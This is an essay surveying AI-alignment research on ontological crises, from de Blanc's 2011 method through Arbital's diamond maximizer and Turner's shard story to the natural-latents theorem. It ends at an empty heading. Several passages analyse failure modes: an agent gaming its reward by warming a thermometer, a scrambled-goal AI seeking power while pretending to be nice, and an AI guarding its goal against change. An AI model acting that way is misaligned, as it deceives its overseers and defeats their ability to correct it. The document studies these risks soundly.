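# Ontological crises in an AI's values: how goals should carry over to a new model of the world

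## Muehlhauser's question and de Blanc's method

An agent faces an ontological crisis when it accepts a new model of the world in which its goal is not well defined. Peter de Blanc named the problem in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), a short paper for the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Later that year Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's new executive director, included the problem in a list of open questions for people who wanted to make advanced AI safe. He asked, "How can an agent keep a stable utility function through ontological shifts?"

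De Blanc gives the example of an agent that knows only classical physics and has the job of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature. The agent's ontology is the set of states, objects and relations its model uses to describe the world, in this case atoms that move about. Its utility function is a rule that gives each possible state of the world a number, and the agent tries to make that number high. Since temperature depends on how atoms move, a programmer can write the rule in terms of atoms. The agent sees only instrument readings and works out the atoms' motion from them, so the atoms are latent variables, quantities that a model uses to explain observations but that are not themselves observed.

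Now the agent learns quantum physics. Atoms are neither fundamental nor sharply defined in the new model, which may not refer to them at all. The old rule still needs the atoms' motion as an input, but the new model doesn't provide it. The agent may therefore predict the world better than before but be unable to tell good outcomes from bad ones.

Muehlhauser published his list, *So You Want to Save the World*, in December 2011; MIRI's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Progress Report, December 2011* (2012) includes it among that month's articles. He filed the question under "Safe AI Architectures" rather than "Safe AI Goals", which makes sense because the difficulty does not depend on which goal the agent has. The entry just before it is about how to give an AI a utility function over the external world instead of a reward signal. An agent without such a utility function never faces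 the crisis. In an earlier draft of the list, Muehlhauser had put the question more narrowly, asking about an "AIXI-like agent". AIXI is Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of a universal agent, which tries to maximise the values arriving in its reward channel.

The entry is three sentences long. Muehlhauser quoted de Blanc's statement of the problem and added that the paper's possible solutions "need to be developed further". In *Proposal for "Open Problems in Friendly AI"* (2012), he said that the list covered broad categories of questions and did not explain the technical research agenda.

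### Why not tie the goal to what the agent perceives?

De Blanc considers and rejects an easy solution, which is to define the agent's goal in terms of the inputs it receives. The possible sequences of inputs stay the same however much the agent's model of the world changes, so the goal survives any change of model. AIXI works this way, and so, in part, do humans and other animals.

De Blanc objects that the people who build an agent care about what it does to its surroundings. A reward signal is only a proxy for that, and it is part of a system outside the utility function that the agent may try to manipulate. For example, if the temperature agent's goal is a certain thermometer reading, it can succeed by warming the thermometer instead of the room. De Blanc wants the utility function to refer to the room, and he accepts that the agent may then face an ontological crisis.

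### The method, step by step

De Blanc works with a simple class of ontologies that he calls finite state models. Such a model has a finite number of hidden states, which are latent variables in the sense above. At each time step the agent performs an action, the model moves to a hidden state that depends on the action and the previous state, and the agent receives a sensor symbol that depends only on the current state. Chance may play a part in both the state and the symbol.

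De Blanc writes all of this as matrices. Each action x has a transition matrix Tˣ (the x is a label, not a power), whose columns give the probabilities of the next state from each current state. One output matrix A gives the probability of each sensor symbol in each state. With n states, m actions and s sensor symbols, a model consists of m matrices of size n × n and one of size s × n. De Blanc assumes that the agent's body fixes the actions and sensor symbols, so they are the same in every model the agent considers.

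Call the old model O₀ and the new one O₁. The utility function U takes states of O₀. De Blanc looks for a map φ that goes backwards, from each new state to the old states it corresponds to. The new utility function is then U∘φ: translate the new state into old terms, and apply the old rule. The map is stochastic, meaning that it can send a new state to a probability distribution over several old ones. The utility of a new state s is in that case an average:

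U₁(s) = Σᵢ φᵢₛ U(i)

where φᵢₛ is the probability that φ assigns to old state i, given new state s.

The result now depends on the choice of φ, for which de Blanc sets three conditions. It should depend only on the structure of the two models, not on how their states are labelled. If the models are isomorphic (the same structure under different labels), φ should be an isomorphism, an exact matching of states. If they are nearly isomorphic, φ should nearly be one. He defends the third condition by arguing that both models describe the same reality, so each should resemble that reality and therefore the other model. This is the weakest step in the paper, because a model can predict an agent's observations tolerably well and still have a very different structure from its successor. The move from atoms to quantum states seems to be such a case.

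The first condition also has a drawback that de Blanc does not discuss. Suppose two states in the old model have the same sensor symbols and the same behaviour under every action, but the goal values only one of them. The structure then provides no way for φ to distinguish the valued state from the other.

To measure how close a map comes to an isomorphism, de Blanc introduces a second map, from old states to new ones. He calls it φ⁻¹, though it need not be a true inverse. He then asks for bisimulation, a notion from computer science in which each model can simulate the other. To predict an action's effect in the new model, one can translate the current state into the old model with φ, apply the old transition matrix, and translate the result back with φ⁻¹. The result should be close to the new model's direct prediction. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should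 also agree about sensor readings.

"Close" here means a small Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution q approximates another, p:

D(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ)

It is zero when the two are identical. If the true chances of "warm" and "cold" are 50:50 and the approximation has them at 25:75, the divergence is about 0.14 with natural logarithms. Swap the two distributions and it is about 0.13, so the order matters. An approximation that gives zero probability to something that can really happen has an infinite divergence. For matrices, de Blanc adds up the divergences of the columns. The programmer, or a search program, then picks φ and φ⁻¹ to minimise

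Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

The two sensor terms here differ from those in the printed paper, which are D(A₁‖φ⁻¹A₀φ) and D(A₀‖φA₁φ⁻¹). Those products have mismatched dimensions because A₀ outputs a distribution over sensor symbols, while φ⁻¹ needs one over old states. In his prose, de Blanc asks that A₀∘φ be close to A₁ and A₁∘φ⁻¹ be close to A₀, which implies the corrected form.

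In the comments on *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, the LessWrong post that opened discussion of the paper in May 2011, one reader asked why de Blanc had picked the Kullback-Leibler divergence when it is not symmetrical. Although the individual divergences are asymmetrical, their sum stays the same if the old and new models are swapped along with the two maps. But the reader was right that the paper gives no argument for this measure over others. Another commenter thought the search for specific algorithms "doomed or at least highly premature", because choosing an ontology involves so many hard philosophical problems.

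### A corridor with one cell too many

De Blanc tested the criterion on one small example. An agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and trying to move past either end leaves it where it is. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells and must work out where it should stand.

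The intuitive answer is the right-hand end of the corridor. De Blanc allows, "stretching plausibility a bit", that one step short of the end might also be defensible, since the corridor is longer than the agent expected, but any other answer seems wrong.

He searched for φ by hill-climbing, starting from random values and repeatedly making small changes that improved the score. Different runs got stuck at different local optima, so he took the best of ten. The table gives the resulting map and the utilities that follow for de Blanc's goal and for a graded goal, added here as a test, in which the four old cells are worth 0, 1, 2 and 3.

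| New cell | Old cell under φ | Utility, goal "right end" | Utility, graded goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | 1.495 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The original goal carries over cleanly. Only the fifth cell has any value, so the agent walks to the right end. The graded goal also carries over reasonably well, becoming about (0, 1, 1.5, 2, 3). The new middle cell has no single counterpart in the old model, so φ splits it almost evenly between the two old middle cells, and its utility is about halfway between theirs.

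The ends translate well because each has its own sensor symbol in both models. So although de Blanc refuses to define goals on percepts, his method relies on percepts to find what the goals refer to. The inner cells all look alike to the agent, so their translation is less precise. If the goal had been to stand in the second of the four cells, the agent would value the second cell in the new model at 1 and the third at about 0.5.

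Simulating one step shows the same looseness. If the agent starts in the third of the five cells and moves right, it should arrive in the fourth. In the old model, φ puts it in cell 2 or 3 with about equal probability, the move takes it to cell 3 or 4, and φ⁻¹ translates the result back to the new model. With the printed values, the correct cell gets a probability of only 0.36, and the far right cell gets 0.50. De Blanc remarks that translating from one model to the other and back nearly recovers the starting information. This is true of the end cells, but the round trip returns the middle cell to itself with a probability of only 0.276.

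None of this would have surprised de Blanc, who wrote that he wanted to start the discussion of ontological crises, not finish it. He calls the method ad hoc. It works only for finite state models, and large ones require too much computation. He leaves open what to do when the agent's sensors or motors change, when the two models use time steps of different lengths, or when a model is continuous. Because the method can't yet handle continuous models, it doesn't cover the physics example that motivates the paper.

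In practice, de Blanc expects programmers to specify a whole family of possible ontologies, write the utility function for one of them, and have it translated to all the others before they switch the agent on. This prevents a crisis while the agent is running, but only if the family includes the model that the agent later adopts. As an alternative, he suggests a single model in which only some states have utilities and the agent generalizes to the rest, but he does not say how it should do so.

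### Staircases and meta-preferences

Thomas Colthurst asked whether U∘φ is the right thing to compute, in comments he wrote in 2013 and reposted on LessWrong in October 2018. In his example, a robot wants to get as far as possible along a line of ten positions, 0 to 9, so U(x) = x. It then finds that there are really a hundred positions, ten for each old one. Translated through φ, its goal becomes a staircase. Positions 30 to 39 are all worth 3, so the robot has no reason to move from 30 to 39, but a step from 39 to 40 gains it a full point. Colthurst thinks the robot surely wanted something smooth, like x/10.

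A commenter replied that de Blanc's φ is stochastic, so if the probabilities shift gradually from one old position to the next, the average does too, and the steps disappear. The corridor example partly supports this. The graded goal gained an intermediate value of 1.5, where a deterministic map would have had to choose 1 or 2, but its values rise by 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 1 instead of by an even 0.75. The smoothing is a by-product of searching for good predictions, and the criterion doesn't require it. The uneven spacing would affect how an agent weighs a gamble between cells.

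Colthurst's remedy starts from a prior over utility functions, a ranking of how plausible each one is before considering the old goal. The robot then picks the most plausible function whose average over each group of new states equals the old utility of that group. The prior comes from what he calls "meta-preferences", preferences about what one's goals should look like. Candidates include smoothness, respect for symmetries, and simplicity. He admits that naming meta-preferences doesn't show how to construct them, and that the designer has to supply them as well as the goal.

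Colthurst's best case for needing meta-preferences concerns risk. Suppose a programmer makes a robot risk-averse about a resource X, so that it prefers a sure gain to an even chance of twice as much. Later the robot discovers a resource Y that nobody had thought of. Neither the old utility function nor a map between states determines whether the robot should be risk-averse about Y. The argument is persuasive, but Colthurst's proposal mostly shifts the difficulty to the programmer, because anyone who could write down the right meta-preferences for unknown physics would already have solved much of the original problem.

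His smaller complaint was that we may not need to construct φ. The evidence that leads a scientist to a new theory usually also suggests how the old quantities fit into it. Special relativity, for example, limited the possible velocities and came with a rule for combining them.

### What a bad translation does

In an October 2011 post, Stuart Armstrong thought de Blanc's approach sensible and asked what happens when such approaches fail. His example is an agent that maximises pleasure over time and then discovers relativity, in which time depends on motion. Depending on how the goal carries over, the agent might accelerate happy people to nearly the speed of light, or forbid them to move.

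Armstrong's ranking contradicts the natural intuition that an AI is safer the more of its goal survives. The most harmless case is an AI that can no longer make sense of the world. He thinks this is very unlikely, since the AI's own observations and deductions presumably led it to the new model. He rates the danger as low if the utility function is so scrambled that the AI's actions cannot affect its value, because the AI will probably do nothing. If the function is scrambled but the AI can still affect its value, he rates the danger as very high. Such an AI will seek power and pretend to be nice, though its goal may be bizarre enough for people to notice.

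He thinks the worst result is a goal that resembles the old one with a lot of noise added. Human values are complex, so the errors would probably be ruinous, and the resemblance would make them hard to spot. A goal with a little noise is only slightly better. It would most likely end badly too, but some precautions built into the original goal might still work.

Commenters disputed the reassuring end of this scale. One warned that when the top-level goal stops giving direction, a subsystem may carry on coherently in its place. Another objection was that an AI that can hardly affect its utility might gather resources in case it finds a way. Armstrong answered that he meant a utility that is impossible to influence, not merely difficult. Another reader replied that nothing is impossible, since the AI might suspect that its hardware is faulty. Armstrong's answer preserves the category but leaves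 fairly few cases in it. His point about noise is more convincing, and it applies directly to de Blanc's method, which is designed to produce an approximate copy of the old goal.

One commenter objected that an AI whose beliefs and goals are written in the same ontology would never abandon that ontology. It would either grow more confused or explain new observations in terms of the old ontology. Its utility function would keep applying, but no longer to the things its designers had in mind. If that is right, there may be no moment of crisis to detect.

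### Do humans know how to do this?

De Blanc ends by noting that people go through ontological crises too. He proposes finding out which cognitive algorithms they use to resolve them, to help build agents that serve human values. Wei Dai doubted that such algorithms exist. Wei Dai's *Ontological Crisis in Humans* (2012) begins with a robot that collects spare change around the house. Its model of the world contains everyday objects, and its utility function takes a list of them as input. When a prankster upgrades the model to particle physics, the function receives inputs it cannot process, and the robot crashes.

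Dai argues that people have learned the same physics without crashing because they never switched to it as their basic model. Their everyday model still has a self, other people and dumb matter as its basic entities, and pain is something like a tag attached to a person. They have added rules for consulting physics in special circumstances. Dai calls this "rather clever", since nobody has to decide which patterns of particles amount to pain. He doubts that it can work in a future with huge numbers of copies of one person, or with group minds that have no clear boundaries between individuals.

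The LessWrong page offers a believer's loss of faith in God as a clear human example of an ontological crisis. Dai considers it a mild one at most, because a world of gods, selves, other people and matter hardly differs from the same world without the gods. *Ontological Crises* (2018), a post on the Bayesian Investor blog, makes the related complaint that descriptions of these crises tend to use cases where it is moderately obvious how humans would want to resolve them.

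Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the institute, was more hopeful. In 2014 he pointed out that people discovered brains are made of neurons and still understood what it means to be happy. Dai disagreed again, saying that humans have no such ability in a form general enough to build into an AI, so the problem is one of philosophy, not reverse engineering. Yudkowsky's example doesn't settle the disagreement, because Dai's account predicts the same outcome, with people keeping their old idea of a happy person and attaching the neurons to it. Harder cases would be better evidence. When a reader of Dai's post asked for a real example of trouble, one reply was the question of when a foetus or an animal can feel pain that matters morally. The everyday model can't answer that question, and people disagree about what should replace it.

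Dai also raises the possibility, which de Blanc's paper leaves aside, that some crises have no principled translation. Evolution left humans with a patchwork model of the world, and perhaps nothing in physics corresponds to it well enough. He hopes that a general procedure for moving from any ontology to any other might settle several ethical problems at once. Later writers called the first part of that task "ontology identification", which means finding the things in a given model that a goal stated in other terms refers to.

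## Whether goals need a special procedure: the diamond example

De Blanc held that an agent needs a well-defined procedure for carrying its goal into a new model of the world. MIRI included one part of that task, ontology identification, in its research programme. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) asked how to do ontology identification and which kinds of world model allow it.

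Soares and Fallenstein reached the problem by asking how to score an agent. An existing measure of machine intelligence, from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, counts the reward an agent collects. That reward depends only on what the agent observes, so the measure has the flaw that de Blanc saw in goals defined on inputs. Soares and Fallenstein wanted to score what happens in the world instead, but people state their goals in terms of things like money or flourishing humans, not as rules about complete histories of the world. Even a goal about diamond, which has a known atomic structure, is hard to specify, because it refers to atoms and the agent's model may be an arbitrary computer program. Atoms are much harder to find in a program that models quantum physics than in one that models atomic physics.

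MIRI's case for studying idealised agents rests on a comparison with chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the whole tree of possible moves. No computer could do that, but the description made clear what a practical chess program has to approximate. MIRI wanted a similar description for goals before anyone built a smarter-than-human machine out of poorly understood heuristics. In January 2015, MIRI's announcement *New report* introduced the last of six major reports on the agenda, a paper by Soares on how a machine could learn what to value.

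### A machine for making diamonds

Yudkowsky (2015), in *Diamond maximizer*, turned the problem into the challenge of describing a program that would make as much diamond as physically possible if it ran on an enormous computer. Diamond is much simpler to define than human happiness, so if the task is still hard, the complexity of human values can't be the only reason. He defines a carbon atom as a nucleus with six protons and any number of neutrons, and counts the carbon atoms bonded to exactly four others. An earlier version of the definition used three, and a reader, Malcolm Ocean, asked whether it should be four. Carbon atoms bonded to three others make graphite, so a machine that followed the earlier wording could have met its goal by making graphite.

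Arbital's companion article, *Ontology identification problem*, describes two things the programmers may not know. The first is the substrate, meaning what diamonds are ultimately made of. The programmers can define carbon by its protons and protons by their quarks, but something unknown may lie beneath quarks. The second is the representation, meaning which part of the agent's model stands for a diamond. They might be unable to find that part even if they knew physics perfectly.

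AIXI, Hutter's reward-maximising agent, is an extreme case of the second difficulty. It considers every computer program that could turn its actions into the observations and rewards it receives, and gives the most weight to short programs that have predicted well.

To make AIXI pursue diamonds, a programmer would have to read the number of diamonds off these programs. The programmer can interpret a program's output, because it has the same format as the signal from AIXI's webcam, but has no general way to interpret what goes on inside. One program might contain an atom-by-atom model of the world in an unknown format. Another might simulate a different universe, in which a superintelligent civilisation evolves and tries to predict the signal from AIXI's webcam. To count diamonds there, the programmer would have to find the civilisation, decode its thoughts, and hope that it had already worked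 out how much diamond AIXI's world contains. Rewarding AIXI for pictures of diamonds doesn't help, because it could then put pictures in front of the webcam.

### Believing in a giant atomic computer

The obvious fix is to allow only models that the programmers understand. Arbital describes an agent that considers only hypotheses in which the universe is made of classical atoms, roughly as physicists saw them in 1900. Each model lists every atom with its type and bonds, so a short program can count the carbon atoms with four carbon neighbours in any future the agent considers. A fixed rule converts simulated light falling on the webcam into predicted data. The programmers then know exactly how the agent represents the world, and the only remaining source of trouble is what the world is actually made of.

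The real universe is quantum-mechanical, but quantum physics is not among the agent's hypotheses, so the agent can't adopt it. Instead, it comes to believe the simplest atomic explanation of the evidence, which is that a giant computer made of classical atoms is simulating quantum physics and sending the results to the webcam. The simulation contains no atoms of the kind the agent counts, so the agent tries to make diamond in the universe outside the computer, though no one knows what it would actually do.

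Arbital compares this agent to one that accepts quantum physics but cares only about carbon that is a basic ingredient of the universe. The two behave identically, as a little algebra shows. An agent picks the action a with the highest expected utility:

V(a) = Σₕ P(h) U(h, a)

Here P(h) is the probability of hypothesis h, and U(h, a) is the utility if h is true and the agent does a. The atomic agent gives every quantum hypothesis a probability of zero, so those terms vanish. The other agent gives the quantum hypotheses nearly all the probability, but it assigns them the same utility whatever it does, so they add the same amount to every action. In both cases only the atomic hypotheses affect the choice. Suppose the second agent is 99.9999% sure of quantum physics and gives the atomic universe a one-in-a-million chance of being real. It will still choose to make one gram of diamond in the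 atomic universe over turning a real planet into diamond.

Unlike the agent in the crisis de Blanc described, which accepts the new model and loses its goal, the atomic agent keeps its goal but never accepts the new model.

Common sense suggests a better reaction: accept nuclear physics and decide that "carbon" in the utility function now means a nucleus with six protons. Arbital calls this utility rebinding and says that nobody has even a candidate formula for it. That seems slightly too strong, since de Blanc's map between models is a candidate, though only for small finite models. Programmers can't avoid the problem by starting from quantum physics, because physicists have known about quantum fields for less than a century and may yet find something more fundamental.

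A real agent would probably need rebinding long before it discovered new physics. It would think about wings when doing aerodynamics and atoms only when doing chemistry, and it might at any time find a more efficient way to represent diamonds. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), a thesis from the University of Tartu, treats changes of granularity as one category within a family of problems that differ in difficulty and need different methods. That seems right, because an agent that learns its corridor has five cells instead of four has a much easier problem than one that learns the kind of atom it counts doesn't exist.

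### Finding diamond in a model that changes

Arbital's first proposal is a compromise between AIXI's arbitrary programs and the atomic agent's fixed physics. The agent would state its hypotheses in a language that can describe any computable world, but in which humans know how to find causes and categories. One example is a dynamic Bayesian network, which models how variables influence one another from each moment to the next. The hope is that the simplest successful model would already contain a category for diamond, even if it were labeled only with a number. But the best network might simulate another program that in turn simulates the world, and humans would again not know how to find the diamonds.

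If the agent's model is readable, a program could search it for anything that fits a description of diamond, such as objects made of six Xs, six Ys and six Zs, each sharing Xs with four similar objects in a tetrahedral arrangement. The program could run again whenever the model changed. This works only if the programmers can guess how a model they have never seen will represent carbon. The agent must also treat the result as a fact about what its goal already was. Otherwise it might rearrange the world so that the search finds something easier to make.

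Programmers could instead show the agent pictures of diamonds and define the goal as whatever causes the pictures. But every picture has several causes, including the camera. Arbital attributes a stranger objection to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. If an agent is advanced enough to think about distant superintelligences, and believes that they run many simulations of agents like itself, it may conclude that it is probably in one. The most likely cause of its pictures is then whatever the simulators choose.

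When several things in the new model fit the goal, Arbital recommends that the agent ask its programmers rather than pursue a mixture of them. But the agent must first identify its programmers in the new model. If it thinks of them as things made of carbon atoms, and the new model contains only quantum fields, it won't know whom to ask. The programmers could inspect the model themselves, though they might have to do so after every change. That may be enough for a limited system whose representation changes slowly. Arbital accepts that developers are more likely to avoid this problem in practice than many other problems.

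### What counts as carbon

An agent that learns about neutrons has to decide whether carbon-14 counts as carbon, since it forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two more neutrons. The old goal doesn't settle this, because its author had indivisible atoms in mind. The two descriptions of carbon above differ on this point, since Yudkowsky's "any number of neutrons" includes carbon-14, while the search for six of each particle excludes it. That search also excludes carbon-13, which makes up about 1% of natural carbon.

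This hardly matters for diamonds, but it matters a great deal in Arbital's comparison case, which is how much to care about chimpanzees. Most people's concern for persons is about whole human minds. Once they learn that minds have parts, they can ask how much to care about a creature with only some of them. A chimpanzee can plan and feel empathy, but it has a smaller frontal cortex and no recursive language. People could agree on every fact about its brain and still disagree about how much it matters. Anyone who defines "person" in terms of brain regions and abilities answers that question, even if they don't mean to.

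This is a serious difficulty for any purely structural method, including de Blanc's. The map that best preserves predictions will assign chimpanzees to some category, but for reasons unrelated to how much they matter. Arbital suggests separating the formal part of the problem from the rest. A method might first rebind the goal to the clear cases, such as carbon-12, and then identify the doubtful ones so that the agent can ask about them.

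### Is hand-coding to blame?

The main objection is that nobody should write the goal by hand in the first place. One commenter on the Arbital article thought the problem was an artefact of the diamond example. Diamond is so easy to define that people are tempted to specify a model of the world and say what diamond is within it. Everyone agrees that this approach would fail for human values, and the commenter thought it would almost as obviously fail for diamond.

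The commenter preferred indirect methods, in which the agent learns from its perceptions what words refer to. After adopting a new physics, the agent could relearn what a programmer is by the same process it first used. It probably wouldn't need to, because its idea of what "programmer" refers to would adjust along with its other beliefs. That idea would even help it choose between theories, since a physics in which programmers couldn't exist would conflict with what it already knew.

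The reader of Armstrong's 2011 post who said that some AIs would never abandon their ontology had made a similar argument. The atomic agent is such an AI, and the reader thought designers were quite unlikely to build one. The reader argued that a more realistic system would have to apply its values to unfamiliar things well before any ontological crisis, and that if it did this well, it would very probably continue to do so during a crisis.

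Others questioned the research strategy. Christiano, commenting on Yudkowsky's article, doubted that the diamond problem was much easier than the one people really care about. In a related online discussion, a critic argued that any method that could infer people's goals from their behaviour would also deal with ontology identification, so a special solution would add little. The researcher on the other side mostly agreed and became more interested in approaches that avoid the problem, but still saw a use for simple versions of ontology identification in machines that carry out concrete physical tasks.

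Soares and Fallenstein had already answered part of the objection. They agreed that nobody could write out human values and that a machine would have to learn them, but they pointed out that the labels in its training data have to describe something. If the trainers label states of the agent's world model, the labels may stop making sense when the model changes. If they label observations, the agent must work out which objects in its model the labels refer to before it can learn which outcomes are good. It may also learn the wrong goal from the labels. For example, an agent that has seen many happy humans labelled "good" might build simple animatronic figures that imitate happiness.

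They also distinguished understanding a goal from having it. People know that sex is pleasurable because it leads to reproduction, and they use contraceptives anyway. In the same way, an advanced AI could work out what its programmers meant by "diamond" under the new physics and still not have the goal of making any. The Arbital commenter's argument is convincing for the AI's beliefs, which should adjust by themselves, but weaker for its goals. A goal follows the updated concept only if it was tied to that concept, and not to something that used to correlate with it.

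The commenter accepted that getting agents to care about things in the world was a real problem, but found diamond-making a very strange way to approach it. The commenter added that people at MIRI fell back on a subtler justification when pressed, and that nobody had published it.

### Goals learned from rewards

By 2022 the dispute had moved to goals that an AI acquires in training. Turner (2022), in *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, told a deliberately speculative story about using ordinary training methods, without a definition of diamond, to get an AI to make lots of it. Turner aimed only to show that people can instil a goal of their choice, so the story counts as a success even though the AI kills everyone.

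The AI first learns to predict a large body of data. Turner expects this to give it many human-like concepts, including diamond. It then learns to act by imitating people, some of whom are seeking diamonds. Next, the trainers reward it for approaching a diamond and penalise it for approaching a sapphire, a shiny white object that isn't a diamond, or a group of chairs. The concept of diamond separates the rewarded cases from the penalised ones, so the training should strengthen decisions that rely on it. Turner calls the result a diamond "shard", an influence on the AI's decisions that becomes active in certain contexts.

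The tasks progress from walking to a diamond, to simulated chess games, to difficult real-world mazes, but each ends with a diamond. The AI's model of the world keeps developing as the tasks get harder. It may form alien concepts that could replace its concept of a diamond, but each reward strengthens its use of the existing concept. Once the AI understands its own training, it protects its goal, because it would make fewer diamonds if it stopped caring about them. It never needs an exact definition of a diamond, since it aims for typical ones.

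Turner listed "catastrophic ontological shift" as an open question. An AI that believes it is a robot may discover that it is running on a server farm, and it is unclear whether its desire to be "near" diamonds would still work. He expected further thought to resolve this.

The story depends on early lessons continuing to influence the AI as it grows. One commenter on *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* doubted this would happen in very large networks, where each training step makes only a small change and the order of the lessons may matter less. Another reader pointed out that to have a goal, the AI must combine its concept of diamond with other concepts, such as "produce" or "approach", and might combine them wrongly.

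Soares replied to Turner in October 2022. He expected the training to produce either an unintelligent robot that steers towards diamonds or, with harder tasks, an AI with many other goals. Some would resemble the intended goal, such as a liking for glittering things, and others would involve aims like understanding the world. Once the AI could reflect on these goals, what it ended up valuing would depend heavily on how it resolved the conflicts between them. Humans face the same uncertainty. Someone who cares more about people close at hand might decide on reflection to care just as much about distant strangers, or might decide that the stronger feeling was a mistake.

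Turner answered that an AI with a strong diamond shard would reject any settlement that led to fewer diamonds. This gives the AI a motive to keep its goal, but not a method for doing so. To compare settlements, the AI has to count the diamonds under each, and after a change of ontology it may not know what to count. Aiming for typical diamonds helps in ordinary cases, because a stone on a table is still there after the AI learns about quarks. But this approach doesn't define "near" for a mind spread across a server farm.

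A direct experiment would be to train a goal into a system, change the system's model of the world so that it no longer contains the terms the goal was defined in, and observe what the system then pursues. Good behaviour in unfamiliar situations is weaker evidence, because the system may still be describing those situations with its original concepts.

Soares also thought Turner had answered a different question. MIRI's problem calls for an agent that definitely optimises one simple thing, even in an unrealistic setting with unlimited computing power. A solution would show how to point an intelligent system at a target. He thought that training an AI around diamonds and hoping some of the goal survives would teach little about that, even if it worked. Turner replied that MIRI had chosen the wrong problem. He thought an agent devoted to a single quantity was "anti-natural" and extremely hard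 to build, and that assuming unlimited computing power encouraged a misleading picture of how agents choose. MIRI's agent foundations agenda, which included ontology identification, is now defunct.

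## Whether concepts can survive a change of model

Turner's story works only if the AI keeps its concept of a diamond as its model of the world grows. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks that some concepts are bound to survive these changes, and he and David Lorell have proved a theorem about which ones. He came to the question through a problem about human values.

In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), Wentworth argued that people value things in their own models of the world, not the observations that those models explain. A person may want strangers they will never meet to be happy, and wants a smiling friend to be happy rather than just look happy. Happiness is a latent variable in the person's model, and so are trees and cars. An AI that learns such values from people's reactions can easily get them wrong. Suppose it asks someone to rank pictures of possible worlds. The person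 will mark down a world whose news broadcasts show mass graves, but not one where the killing goes unreported, so the AI may conclude that the person wants massacres kept out of the news.

The AI also has to choose which model to use. The person's model may predict the world badly, but the AI's own better model may not contain the variables that the person cares about. The pointers problem is to work out which things in the world, or in another model, correspond to the latent variables in a person's model, and what "correspond" should mean. One reviewer of the post called this very similar to de Blanc's problem, except that the goal passes from a human to an AI instead of from an agent's old model to its new one.

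The same reviewer sketched a way to avoid having to translate the goal after the model changes. The designer fixes a loose model of the world, which leaves many probabilities unspecified, and defines the goal on its states. The agent then considers only hypotheses that come with a map from their own states to those of the loose model. The resulting goal has the same form as de Blanc's U∘φ, but the agent doesn't need to search for the map because it comes with the hypothesis. The drawback is that the agent can never accept a hypothesis without such a map, so the loose model must be compatible with whatever physics turns out to be true.

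### When nothing matches

Some concepts refer to things that don't exist. Wentworth's example is a person who cares about the happiness of ghosts. A reader suggested a harder case, in which someone justifies almost all their values as ways of making their ancestors happy, then learns that the ancestors no longer exist and can't be happy or sad. This person could give up every value that depended on the ancestors, keep the same values without the justification, or keep the justification in a more abstract sense that doesn't require actual spirits. They could also keep most of their values and revise the ones that ancestor worship had distorted.

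Learning more about the world won't settle which response is right, because all four are compatible with the facts. Another reader thought the AI should work out what concepts people have, adjust them in ways people would endorse on reflection, and use the adjusted concepts. That seems the best available answer, but it makes the outcome depend on people's other preferences, which a general method for matching models can't supply.

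Rao Pärnpuu's thesis *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* discusses a milder case. Someone in the Middle Ages builds a machine that fights disease by killing witches, and measures its success by how much disease remains. When the machine finds that the killings make no difference, it loses the concept of a witch but can still judge its success by the level of disease. The ancestor worshipper has no such separate measure.

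### The natural latents theorem

Wentworth was more hopeful about ordinary objects. The concept of a tree describes a pattern that recurs in many places, so you can learn something about other trees by examining one. Even an alien with a very different model could notice that pattern. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) formalized this idea in *Natural Latents*.

In a hypothetical case, two agents, Alice and Bob, observe two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. They agree on the probability of everything they might observe, but may explain their observations with different latent variables, Λᴬ and Λᴮ. Alice wants a guarantee that her latent variable is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knows the value of his can calculate hers. She wants this guarantee to hold for any latent variable Bob might use that meets a condition called mediation.

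Mediation means that a latent variable explains the whole connection between the two parts. Once you know its value, X₁ tells you nothing more about X₂:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ)

Alice's latent variable must meet this condition too. The theorem says that she has her guarantee if and only if hers also meets a second condition, redundancy, which means that you can work out its value from either part alone:

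Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that meets both conditions a natural latent. One example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. You can estimate the temperature from either of two well-separated chunks of the gas and get almost the same result. Once you know the temperature, the detailed state of one chunk gives you almost no further information about the other.

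A natural latent gives Alice her guarantee because each value of Bob's latent variable goes with exactly one value of hers. Given a value of Bob's variable, X₁ and X₂ are independent by mediation, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. Both equal Alice's variable, so it is independent of itself, which is possible only if it is constant for that value of Bob's.

The proof in the other direction is shorter. Bob can use X₁ as his latent variable. This satisfies mediation, because someone who already knows X₁ can learn nothing more about it from X₂. Alice's variable must then be a function of X₁. Bob could also use X₂, so Alice's variable must be a function of X₂ too. It therefore satisfies the redundancy condition.

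This second half relies on Bob treating raw observations as concepts. Real agents are probably more restricted in what they use as concepts, so a concept that isn't a natural latent may still translate, but this isn't guaranteed. Wentworth and Lorell also give an informal reason to expect many kinds of mind to use natural latents. Any variable that satisfies mediation contains all the information in the natural latent, so the natural latent is the most compact choice for a system with limited capacity.

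### Two thousand coin flips

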